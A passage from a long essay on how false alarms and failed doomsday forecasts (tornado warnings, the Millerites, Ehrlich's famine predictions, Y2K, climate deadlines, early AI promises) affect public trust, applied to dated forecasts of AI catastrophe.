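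But a listener who has lost nearly all trust still shouldn't ignore every warning. If the listener's trust is 8%, a new claim of a 50% chance still implies an actual chance of about 8%. When the possible loss is large enough, precautions make sense even if the person giving the warning is probably exaggerating.

The formula is harder to apply to AI than to a storm. It assumes that the precaution works. If a law would prevent only half the expected loss, the threshold doubles to 10%, so doubting the remedy is a good reason to require stronger evidence of the danger. The loss from extinction is also so great that the formula would justify almost any warning, however improbable the danger. And the formula leaves out how each false alarm affects the response to the next alarm, which is what worries people about crying wolf.

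### False alarms on an icy road

One proposed solution is to warn less often. In 2004 Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters could wait for a higher probability before issuing a warning. Forecasters would miss more events, but the public might take the remaining warnings more seriously. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) tested the idea on students who played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights.

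Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid advised the students to salt when the chance of frost reached a threshold, which varied between groups. Some students also saw the probability of frost. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 nights. The analysis covered 354 students, who rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

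| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Across all groups, trust rose as false alarms became rarer. But students followed the advice most closely at the two middle thresholds, and their decisions were worst when the aid gave the most false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Keeping it at 20% and stating the probability improved compliance and decisions. It also seemed to raise trust, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

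The published version, LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), therefore recommends adding probabilities. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn thought false alarms might play a subtle part in people's failure to heed warnings. The experiment compared false-alarm rates between 53% and 68%, so it can't show what happens at 95%, or when there are almost no false alarms.

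Two results from LeClerc's earlier versions of the task are less encouraging for anyone who has already made a mistake. In one, about 60% of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students gave up on its advice after an average of only three nights. In another, students who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved. A forecaster's first public prediction may therefore matter more than later ones.

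Stating a probability can also weaken a warning. When the chance of frost was about 17% to 23%, students who saw that figure salted less often than those who saw only a predicted temperature, although salting was the better choice. A 20% chance sounds too low to act on. An AI forecaster who says "20% by the end of 2027" may keep people's trust if the date passes and nothing has happened, but persuade fewer of them to act beforehand. The forecaster would probably need to explain why a 20% chance is high enough to justify precautions.

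### Why studies of tornado warnings disagree

Some officials fear that repeated false alarms will make the public complacent. The usual reference for this cry-wolf effect is a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. American tornado warnings are a good test of it, because about three in four are false alarms. For a long time, most field studies of disasters found no such effect. For example, LeClerc cites an analysis suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again.

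Simmons and Sutter (2009) challenged this view in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compared false-alarm rates across the United States with tornado casualties from 1986 onwards. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They controlled for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning, but had no data on who took shelter. Tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be harder to escape, which would produce some of the same pattern even if everyone trusted the warnings.

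*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) measures the response more directly, using interviews with people within a month of a tornado warning in their area. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves, with about 18% lower odds of acting for each ten-percentage-point increase in the rate. Yet people didn't seem to know their county's rate. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false. These ratings didn't predict whether people acted, either. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way.

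*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used people's impressions of accuracy instead. In its regional survey, people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but trust may also affect what people count as an error. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of their county's actual rate. Similarly, supporters of an AI forecaster may barely notice a missed date that critics bring up for years.

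The clearest evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms. The actual figure was about 87%, and perceived and actual rates were unrelated across counties. The actual rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. The researchers call this puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and also respond more often.

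These studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. Some used the real false-alarm rate and others used people's impression of it, which is a poor guide to the real rate. They also measured different responses, including deaths, remembered actions and answers about an imaginary storm. Lim and colleagues list LeClerc and Joslyn among the studies that found no cry-wolf effect. LeClerc and Joslyn found none for the small change from 64% to 60%, but the students with the most false alarms did make worse decisions.

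Trainor and Lim contradict each other about the effect of the real false-alarm rate. Lim's estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor found. Memory may explain the difference, since Trainor's team asked about events within the past month and Lim's asked people to recall a tornado from any time. Lim's county rates are also unreliable, because counties averaged only about 13 warnings over five years, so a few lucky forecasts could change a county's rate a lot.

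A modest cry-wolf effect seems more likely than none, but these studies don't show everyone ignoring later warnings. When Lim's team asked respondents how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical. Respondents felt relieved and grateful when a tornado failed to appear, and no angrier than during the warning.

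People in a community can stop responding to alarms after repeated false ones and no real event. Nautilus describes Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, where the evacuation siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Residents stopped going to the evacuation site, and one said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

The reason for an error matters too. More than 80% of Trainor's respondents took "false alarm" to mean a predicted event that didn't happen, and most of them volunteered an opinion about whether the warning had been justified. Some thought the forecasters had made a reasonable judgment, while others said "they lied to us". *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, advises officials to tell the public why a false alarm occurred and to include uncertainty in every warning.

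### From many tornado warnings to one AI date

People in a tornado zone hear a warning every few months or years and find out within an hour whether it was right. They have also seen tornado damage, so they can doubt a forecaster without doubting the danger. Many people who hear warnings of AI catastrophe have little evidence beyond the speaker's word. If they stop trusting the speaker, they may also stop believing in the danger.

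A forecaster who predicts only human extinction can accumulate misses but can't win trust back by being right. In the worked example, trust rises to 94% if the predicted event occurs, but that increase is useless if the event is human extinction. The forecaster can build a useful record only by also predicting less terrible things, such as which tasks AI will perform by next year, because people can see whether those predictions were right.

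Someone who shelters from a tornado also loses just half an hour, while a country that halts AI development could lose years of medical and economic benefits. Its people would probably not feel grateful when nothing happened. But if the halt had prevented a disaster, that would be hard to prove. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because sheltering doesn't stop a tornado.

Iben Browning's 1990 earthquake forecast is a better parallel for an AI prediction tied to a single date. Browning, a business consultant, gave a 50% chance of a major earthquake around December 3 in the New Madrid seismic zone, which includes parts of Missouri and Arkansas. Nearly all seismologists rejected the forecast, but journalists publicised it widely. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990*, the day passed without an earthquake after some minor panic, yet Browning gets credit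 for making the region more aware and better prepared.

Major and Atwood, in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, studied how believable people found news coverage of the prediction. After the date passed, some people rated the coverage lower, as Bayes' rule would suggest, but others rated it higher. In the worked example, a miss can never raise trust, so the second group must have been judging something other than accuracy. Major and Atwood explain the split with a theory about comforting illusions that help people cope with threats. Some residents may also have been glad that the coverage made them prepare.

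The longer-term effect is less encouraging. *Quake rattle and roll* (Southeast Missourian, 1998) reported on a study by the sociologist John Farley, which found that residents remembered that nothing happened on the day Browning had forecast an earthquake, and weren't very worried about a major one, although the fault is still dangerous. They might have been just as relaxed without his forecast, because people tend to stop worrying about any rare event.

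### The cry-wolf argument within AI safety

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on risks from AI, applied this argument to his own field in 2023. Prominent scientists and company heads had just signed public warnings about extinction, and governments had begun to take the subject seriously. He feared that these efforts had succeeded too soon. He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, but the public was getting the impression that it was close.

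Ó hÉigeartaigh asked readers to imagine a 2028 in which the predicted catastrophe had not happened. People would have seen AI's benefits and its ordinary harms, and politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would look silly. Advocates would then have to persuade leaders who remembered that embarrassment, just as the real danger was approaching. He accepted that short timelines might be right and that even a distant danger might need decades of preparation, and he did not conclude that people should have kept quiet.

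He advised advocates to say plainly that nobody knows the date and that it could well be more than a decade away, then explain why the work has to start now. He also urged them to avoid gloating, to work with people who study AI's present harms, and to plan for a time when the warnings might embarrass politicians who had supported them.

The best objection is that AI would keep improving even if catastrophe was far off. People in 2033 would be surrounded by impressive systems and expect further progress, so they would be unlikely to mock the warnings of 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that this was plausible or even likely. But impressive AI could also make the warnings look worse. If people use it every day without obvious harm, they may conclude that the alarmists nearly deprived them of something wonderful.

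Events up to December 2026 support the objection. AI has advanced faster than superforecasters, AI experts and the public expected, and more Americans now think it will reduce the number of jobs. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario depends on what people think after years without a catastrophe, and only three have passed so far.

Valentine, who joined the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong in 2011, proposed a test in mid-2025. *Consider chilling out in 2028* asks that community to "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as in 2025. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if it falls to a set price. Investors place the order in advance because it is hard to admit a mistake while losing money. Valentine wanted worried people to commit in advance too, since in 2028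 they would probably find new reasons to believe that disaster was close.

Valentine argues that alarm helps people in a burning house but only exhausts them if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades. Valentine also suspects that some people express old emotional pain through fear of AI. That may be true of some individuals, but it is very hard to test, as Valentine admits, and a frightened person can still be right about the danger. The argument about exhaustion doesn't depend on this suspicion, and it fits the EPPM, which predicts fear control when a serious threat has no workable remedy.

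The first reply to the post objected to the date. The commenter wrote that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and few expected anything terrible by 2028. An uneventful 2028 would therefore be weak evidence against their views. The test would be fair only to people who had put most of their probability on 2027. But the most dramatic dates get the most publicity, so the public may judge all AI risk advocates by forecasts that most of them never made.

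The vaguer part of the test is "basically like it does today", which Valentine doesn't claim to define precisely. AI capabilities in December 2026 are already very different from those of mid-2025, but there has been no catastrophe. Valentine writes elsewhere in the post that people should reconsider if they see more signs of growing danger than of "actual manifest doom", which suggests that rapid progress alone would not satisfy the test. Someone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous would say that it should. Without an agreed definition, both sides could claim in January 2028 that they were right.

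Valentine asks for a way to make such forecasts easier to refute, and particularly to tell a mistaken warning from one that prevented the event it predicted. Forecasters could help by writing down, before the date, which AI capabilities and harms they expect by then, and which policies would count as having changed the outcome. If AI companies had kept developing AI at full speed and the predicted capabilities still hadn't arrived, nobody could credit the warning with preventing them.

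### Dates that keep moving

Valentine compares the discussion of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but loops. The danger always seems to be getting closer, even though the predicted date keeps moving later. Many people see this as proof of bad faith, and it reminds them of groups that set a new date for the end of the world each time the last one passes.

However, a forecaster can keep moving the date and still be honest. Suppose an AI milestone has a 20% chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance that it arrives within three years is 49%, and within four years 59%, so the median is always a little over three years away. In January 2027, the forecaster gives a median of early 2030. If the milestone hasn't arrived a year later, the forecaster gives early 2031, and adds another year for each year that passes without it.

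This excuse gets weaker every year. If the forecaster's 20% annual chance is right, the chance of going ten years without the milestone is only 11%. If a listener starts with 60% trust and suspects a tenfold exaggeration, as before, that trust should fall to 55% after one year without the milestone, 35% after five and 16% after ten. Moving the date once is ordinary updating, but continuing to move it for a decade is strong evidence against the forecaster's method.

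These figures hold only if the listener learns nothing else in the meantime. If the forecaster's other predictions about AI come true each year, the listener has reason to keep more trust. It also helps if the forecaster sometimes moves the date closer in response to new evidence, as the AI Futures Project has, because someone who only wanted to avoid embarrassment would always postpone it. A forecaster can also limit the damage by mentioning the change before critics do and giving the old probability next to the new one.

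### Warning too late

An advocate who waits until the danger is obvious can avoid false alarms but may miss real dangers. In the road-salting experiment, the aid gave only eight false alarms with the threshold at 40%, but it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. If a loss is 20 times the cost of a precaution, an adviser who protects their reputation by staying silent when the chance of loss is 30% exposes people to an expected loss six times the cost of the precaution.

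Silence about AI risk is more dangerous because a response takes longer to prepare. A siren can be useful ten minutes before a tornado, but a legislature may need years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. The risk may therefore be probable enough to justify starting work on a law long before there is enough evidence to convince most people. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted early warnings for this reason, despite his fear of a backlash.

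People who offer false reassurance can lose trust too. In 2009, after tremors in L'Aquila, Italy, a laboratory technician predicted a major earthquake. Officials thought the evidence was weak and told the public that the tremors were normal. The following week, an earthquake killed 309 people. Residents said the reassurance had persuaded many of them to stay in their homes. The officials had good reason to reject the technician's prediction, but rejecting it did not justify telling people they were safe.

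Under Bayes' rule, a disaster that an AI sceptic called unlikely should reduce trust in the sceptic, just as a missed date should reduce trust in someone who predicted disaster. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the sceptic states the true probability of a disaster and a 40% chance that the sceptic states only a tenth of it. The sceptic gives a 5% chance of disaster in the coming year. If no disaster happens, the listener's trust should rise from 60% to 74%. If one does, it should fall to 13% (0.03 ÷ 0.23), almost as low as the trust in someone who predicted disaster with 95% confidence and was wrong.

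Quiet years are far more common than disasters, so sceptics of AI risk usually gain a little trust and people who warn about it usually lose a little, even when the warning was sound. Weather forecasters have the opposite incentive, and LeClerc notes that they tend to warn too often because people consider a missed storm worse than a false alarm. Survivors can blame forecasters for a missed storm, but nobody would be left to blame the sceptics after human extinction.

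Todd's scoring already provides a record of AI capability forecasts whose dates were too late, though not of such forecasts for catastrophes. No experiment appears to have tested whether listeners penalise an AI forecaster as heavily for predicting a date several years too late as for predicting one several years too early.

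## Doomsday forecasts that failed, and what followed

Studies of false alarms usually follow people for minutes or months, but a failed forecast can affect a cause for decades. Historians can follow a few famous forecasts for that long and trace what happened to the forecasters, their followers and any policies the forecasts inspired.

### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer from Low Hampton, New York, concluded in 1818 that Jesus would return and the world would end in about 1843. In the Book of Daniel, a sanctuary is to be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took the sanctuary to be the earth, the cleansing to be destruction by fire and each day to be a year. He counted 2,300 years from 457 BC, his date for the order to rebuild Jerusalem, and arrived at 1843. According to American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2025), four other calculations led him to the same year. But he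 chose what the symbols meant, so the agreement between his calculations was weak evidence for the date.

Miller waited until 1831 to preach his discovery. He became famous only after 1839, when a Boston pastor, Joshua Himes, began publicising him with newspapers, charts and an enormous tent. Christian History Institute's *American Adventism* puts the number of believers at more than 50,000, with perhaps a million others curious, while American Heritage puts the number of believers in the hundreds of thousands. Miller was reluctant to name a day. In January 1843 he gave a range, from March 21, 1843 to March 21, 1844, and asked his followers to keep their faith if he was slightly wrong.

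In 1842 a Millerite named G. F. Cox considered what would happen if the world did not end in 1843. He answered that a sentinel should fire ten false alarms rather than let the enemy approach unexpected. This reasoning works only if false alarms do little harm. A sentinel's mistake loses the camp some sleep, but some Millerites left their crops to rot, closed their shops or quit their jobs.

When March 1844 passed, Miller admitted his error but said he still believed the day was near. That August, at a camp meeting in New Hampshire, a preacher recalculated the date as October 22. Excitement rose higher than before, and Miller accepted the new date about two weeks before it arrived. On October 16, one Millerite newspaper's editors announced that they had made no plans for the following week's issue.

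After October 22, most of Miller's followers gave up. Neighbours jeered at them, and mobs attacked some of their meetings. Miller died in 1849, discredited and almost forgotten. Churches that had never endorsed his date suffered too, according to people at the time. Vermont's Baptists called the episode the greatest calamity since their organisation began, and local newspapers reported that religious revivals had nearly stopped. Revivals may have been due for a decline anyway after years of intense activity. Still, AI researchers who avoid naming dates could similarly suffer from other people's failed forecasts.

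One small group of Millerites decided that the cleansing their leader predicted had happened on October 22, but in heaven rather than on earth. This group became the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863. According to EBSCO, it kept the belief that Christ would return soon but moved away from predicting specific dates. It now has more than 20 million members, nearly all of them descended from or converted by people who had never expected Christ to return on October 22.

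### Do believers become more fervent?

The best-known account of how followers react to a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 they and several paid observers joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. When neither came, she reported a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists wrote that the followers, who had avoided publicity until then, called the newspapers and tried to win converts.

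Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy finds it painful to admit it was false, and persuading others that it was true lessens the discomfort. They expected this response only from people who had invested heavily in the belief and had other believers to support them.

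Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that its central claims were false and that the psychologists who wrote it knew this. Martin's group had been looking for converts for months before the flood was due. In August 1954 Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her main followers, sent the prophecy to more than 50 editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none had printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a UFO magazine. The psychologists' notes from before the flood date also describe Laughead and others working hard to convert five teenage boys.

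The researchers also helped cause the behaviour they reported. Martin believed Riecken had a special spiritual rank, and he encouraged the belief. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked her first explanation and left the house. Laughead followed him out. When Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead gave an emotional speech about having sacrificed too much to doubt. Riecken went back inside and said his faith had returned. Martin brightened and started writing the message that God had spared the world.

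The revival was short. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruitment, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled.

Kelly calls Martin's 1955 remark a recantation, but it could also have been a way of saving face. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs after the failure. Kelly answers that such beliefs were common in their circle and didn't depend on the flood. Gulyas also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance survives, which seems right because psychologists have tested it in many later experiments unrelated to Martin. But her group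 is no longer good evidence that a failed prediction makes a movement more zealous.

Studies of other groups don't support that idea either. Kelly cites research on Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses that found no increase in recruitment after a failed prediction, and among Jehovah's Witnesses recruitment fell. In a second article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025), he argues that scholars overestimate how often groups survive because a group that collapses leaves few members to study. Even among the published cases, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Groups that based a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on one person's revelations. The remaining Millerites could go back to the Book of Daniel and revise their argument, but Martin's followers had no source other than her revelations.

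Festinger's theory concerns people who have already committed themselves to a prophecy, such as the Millerites, who became more fervent for a few months in 1844 when they had a new date to look forward to. Outsiders had no such commitment, and when Martin's prophecy failed, the neighbourhood children gathered outside her house and shouted "Blast off". AI risk advocates mostly need to persuade legislators and voters who have sacrificed nothing for the forecast and can drop it without discomfort.

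### Population and famine

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in *Science* with a date in its title, Friday, November 13, 2026. They had fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

As the year approaches 2026.87 (November 13, 2026), the formula's divisor approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. Von Foerster and his colleagues had a sense of humour about the date, but the formula fit well. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, slightly fewer than the actual 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives 26.6 billion, but the actual population was under 8 billion. Birth rates had fallen in the meantime. The forecast was a curiosity by the time DeGeurin (2026) reminded readers of it, a month before it expired, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world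 would end on November 13, 2026*. It is still a useful example for anyone who extrapolates a trend, because it looked sound for about 30 years before it failed badly.

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, made the more influential forecast. He opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The early editions, as the Cato Institute quotes them, said this would happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his scenarios as predictions, and he had written in the book that they were only possibilities. But Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* gives examples of him speaking with complete certainty, such as when he told CBS News in 1970 that "sometime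 in the next 15 years, the end will come."

Famines in the 1970s killed four to five million people, by the economist Stephen Devereux's count, most of them because of war. About a quarter of the world's people were hungry when *The Population Bomb* appeared. By the time of the Smithsonian article, the proportion had fallen to about a tenth, although the population had more than doubled. Farmers had adopted better seeds, fertilisers and irrigation. Later editions of the book moved the predicted famines to the 1980s, according to the Cambridge Blog (2017).

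Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly that the new farming methods had been more successful than he and his wife Anne, who co-wrote the book, had expected. This is a reasonable explanation for the error, but he could not claim that his warning had averted the famines, because he had written that no programme could. Forecasters who say that disaster is certain whatever people do take away the best reason to act. If the disaster doesn't happen, they also lose their best defence, which is that their warning helped prevent it.

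The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would make resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them any rise in the inflation-adjusted price of the whole set over the next ten years, and they would pay him any fall. All five became cheaper in real terms while the world's population grew by more than 800 million. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost over half their real value.

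The bet was a poor test of whether people would starve, because metal prices swing with the economy and Ehrlich could have won in another decade without being right about food. It was much better than *The Population Bomb* at settling an argument, since the two sides had agreed on the event, the date and the method of scoring, and nobody could dispute who had won. Ehrlich paid but didn't change his views. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), he and Anne Ehrlich called the book's basic message even more important than it had been 40 years earlier.

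Ehrlich's failed forecasts did surprisingly little harm to his career. His book sold millions of copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Econlib (2014) wrote that "Few people have done so well by being so wrong". When Ehrlich died in March 2026, opinion of him was still divided. *False Prophets of Doom*, an essay on his death, calls the book "utterly wrong". In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objects to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called him a "visionary" without explaining that his vision included coercive sterilisation. Some audiences may therefore continue to honour a forecaster whom others ridicule.

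Ehrlich's cause did worse than he did. A historian writing in The Conversation credits The Population Bomb with making radical views on population more acceptable, but considers its influence brief and possibly harmful to the population movement. President Nixon set up a commission on population growth, but President Reagan later dismissed people who worried about scarce resources as "Doomsday prophets". Ehrlich's failed famine predictions made them easy to dismiss. But the historian also blames the politics of abortion after 1973, disputes over immigration, abuses under China's one-child policy, and economists who denied that population growth was a problem. The movement would probably have lost support even if Ehrlich had given no dates.

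The worst consequences were for people subjected to coercive population programmes. In the 1970s and 1980s many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for water, ration cards or medical care, and in 1975 alone India sterilised more than eight million people. Several other governments paid health workers by the number of contraceptive devices they inserted. Smithsonian magazine says Ehrlich's statements contributed to the alarm behind such programmes. He supported sterilisation and wanted the United States to press other countries to promote vasectomies, but did not advocate the brutality. India started its family planning programme in 1952, years before Ehrlich's book, so the book can't be the main cause. Still, advocates who worry only about losing credibility if they are wrong overlook the harm governments may do by acting on a false forecast.

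### The year-2000 bug

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. Engineers warned that on January 1, 2000 this could disrupt banks, power grids, aircraft and weapons. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Programmers had worked on the problem for years before most of the public heard of it. A United Nations-backed centre tracked each country's progress, and the United States and Russia cooperated so that neither would mistake a computer error for a missile attack.

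Little went wrong when the Y2K date change came. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. Many people concluded that the alarm had been unfounded, and people who think AI warnings are exaggerated now often compare them to Y2K.

The comparison is unfair to the programmers, who fixed real faults, but it has some basis. Italy, Russia and some other countries spent much less and also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on computers, used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, or fixed faults as they appeared. Some of the money spent elsewhere was therefore probably unnecessary, though nobody could easily have known beforehand which part.

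Anyone who doubted the danger of the Y2K bug could set an unrepaired computer's clock forward to January 1, 2000 to see what would happen. This test distinguishes a mistaken warning from one that prevented the harm, and Valentine wanted a way to make the same distinction for AI forecasts. Researchers can test in a closed environment whether a model will misbehave, but they can't check whether a law prevented a catastrophe, because they can't observe what would have happened without it.

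Y2K also had a known remedy, so governments could act on the warnings, and by late 1999 most were confident that they had done enough. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to control systems much more capable than people.

### Climate deadlines

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts that gave a date for climate catastrophe, all made since the first Earth Day in 1970. Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) reports that 48 of them, or 61%, had expired by the end of 2020 without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date. The average forecast horizon barely changed, from 22 years for the 11 forecasts made before 2000 to 21 years for the 68 later ones.

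The average combines many people's forecasts, so it would stay at 20 years if a new campaigner each year picked a date 20 years off, even if nobody moved a date. Some forecasters did move theirs, though. The researchers single out Ehrlich and Prince Charles (now King Charles III), who repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and gave a new deadline after each one passed. Such warnings are hard to score because a deadline for preventing a collapse can pass years before the collapse itself. If no collapse has happened by the deadline, that doesn't prove the warning wrong, but it is also hard to prove the warning right.

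Forecasts made without any mention of uncertainty were easier to find online, so the public mostly hears the least cautious dates. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for non-scientists. Rode and Fischbeck therefore suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Fame could also explain the difference in visibility, since a prince attracts more coverage than a climatologist however he words his warning.

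Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated forecasting failures undermine trust in climate science, but they counted forecasts and search results and did not survey anyone about trust. They advise forecasters to "think small" by making frequent short-term predictions about many climate variables, so that people can judge each forecaster's accuracy. This resembles the argument that AI forecasters should predict next year's capabilities as well as catastrophe.

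The well-known 12-year climate deadline began as a conditional statement. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. Headlines shortened this to "12 years" to prevent catastrophe. In January 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people feared the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally.

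Scientists, as well as opponents of climate policy, objected to the 12-year slogan. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who had helped write the IPCC report, warned in 2019 that it was misleading whether people took it to mean that chaos would begin in 12 years or that they had 12 years to avert it. Each additional fraction of a degree does more damage, with no sudden jump at 1.5°C. Supporters could reply that few people remember an emissions pathway, and that the slogan was a fair summary of an urgent task.

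Global emissions are still close to record levels, so the world will very probably miss the 2030 target. For most people, the day after the deadline will be ordinary. Those who heard "12 years until the end" will think the scientists were wrong, although the IPCC never said that, while those who heard "12 years to act" may conclude that it is too late to bother. That second reaction would be a form of fear control.

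### Early promises about AI

The founders of AI also made confident forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 30 years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

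Most of these were promises, but one was alarming. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine would soon improve itself to an incalculable level and might keep people as pets if they were lucky. Minsky later denied having given that timeframe. Another hazard of timeline claims is that people may associate a speaker with a journalist's version of the claim for the rest of the speaker's life.

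Government funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s, partly because researchers' predictions had failed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing the field for Britain's Science Research Council, complained that no part of it had produced the major impact researchers had promised. He also argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Britain then ended most of its support for AI.

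Other cuts had different causes. The United States had already withdrawn most of its money for machine translation after a committee found in 1966 that human translators were cheaper and better. From 1969 Congress required defense research to have a direct military purpose, so the Pentagon's research agency became less willing to fund open-ended work on AI.

The timing also suggests that missed forecasts were not the main reason AI lost funding in the 1970s. By 1973 only the ten-year predictions of 1957 had expired. Simon's 20-year forecast ran until 1985, and the generation Minsky allowed had barely begun. Funders were mainly judging what AI could do at the time. Funding recovered in the early 1980s, when companies found uses for programs that imitated specialists' decisions, and fell again later that decade when those programs disappointed their buyers. Sceptics still joke that human-level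 AI has been 20 years away since the 1950s, so the old forecasts may have done more lasting damage to public belief than to funding.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Fixed date | Stated certainty | Did action avert the harm? | Did the date move? | Other evidence for the concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites | A year, then a day | High, with some hedging by Miller | No | Yes | None that outsiders accepted |
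| Dorothy Martin's group | A day | Very high | No | By hours, then days | None |
| *The Population Bomb* | A decade | Very high in public, lower in parts of the book | Better farming helped, but not because of the book | Yes, to the 1980s | Widespread hunger and rapid population growth |
| Year-2000 bug | A day | High about the faults, mixed about the damage | Largely | No | Faults that anyone could reproduce |
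| Climate, "12 years" | A year | High in slogans, lower in the IPCC report | Too early to say | Not so far | Measured warming |
| Early AI forecasts | Ten years to a generation | High | They mostly promised benefits | Later forecasters gave new dates | Programs that solved small problems |

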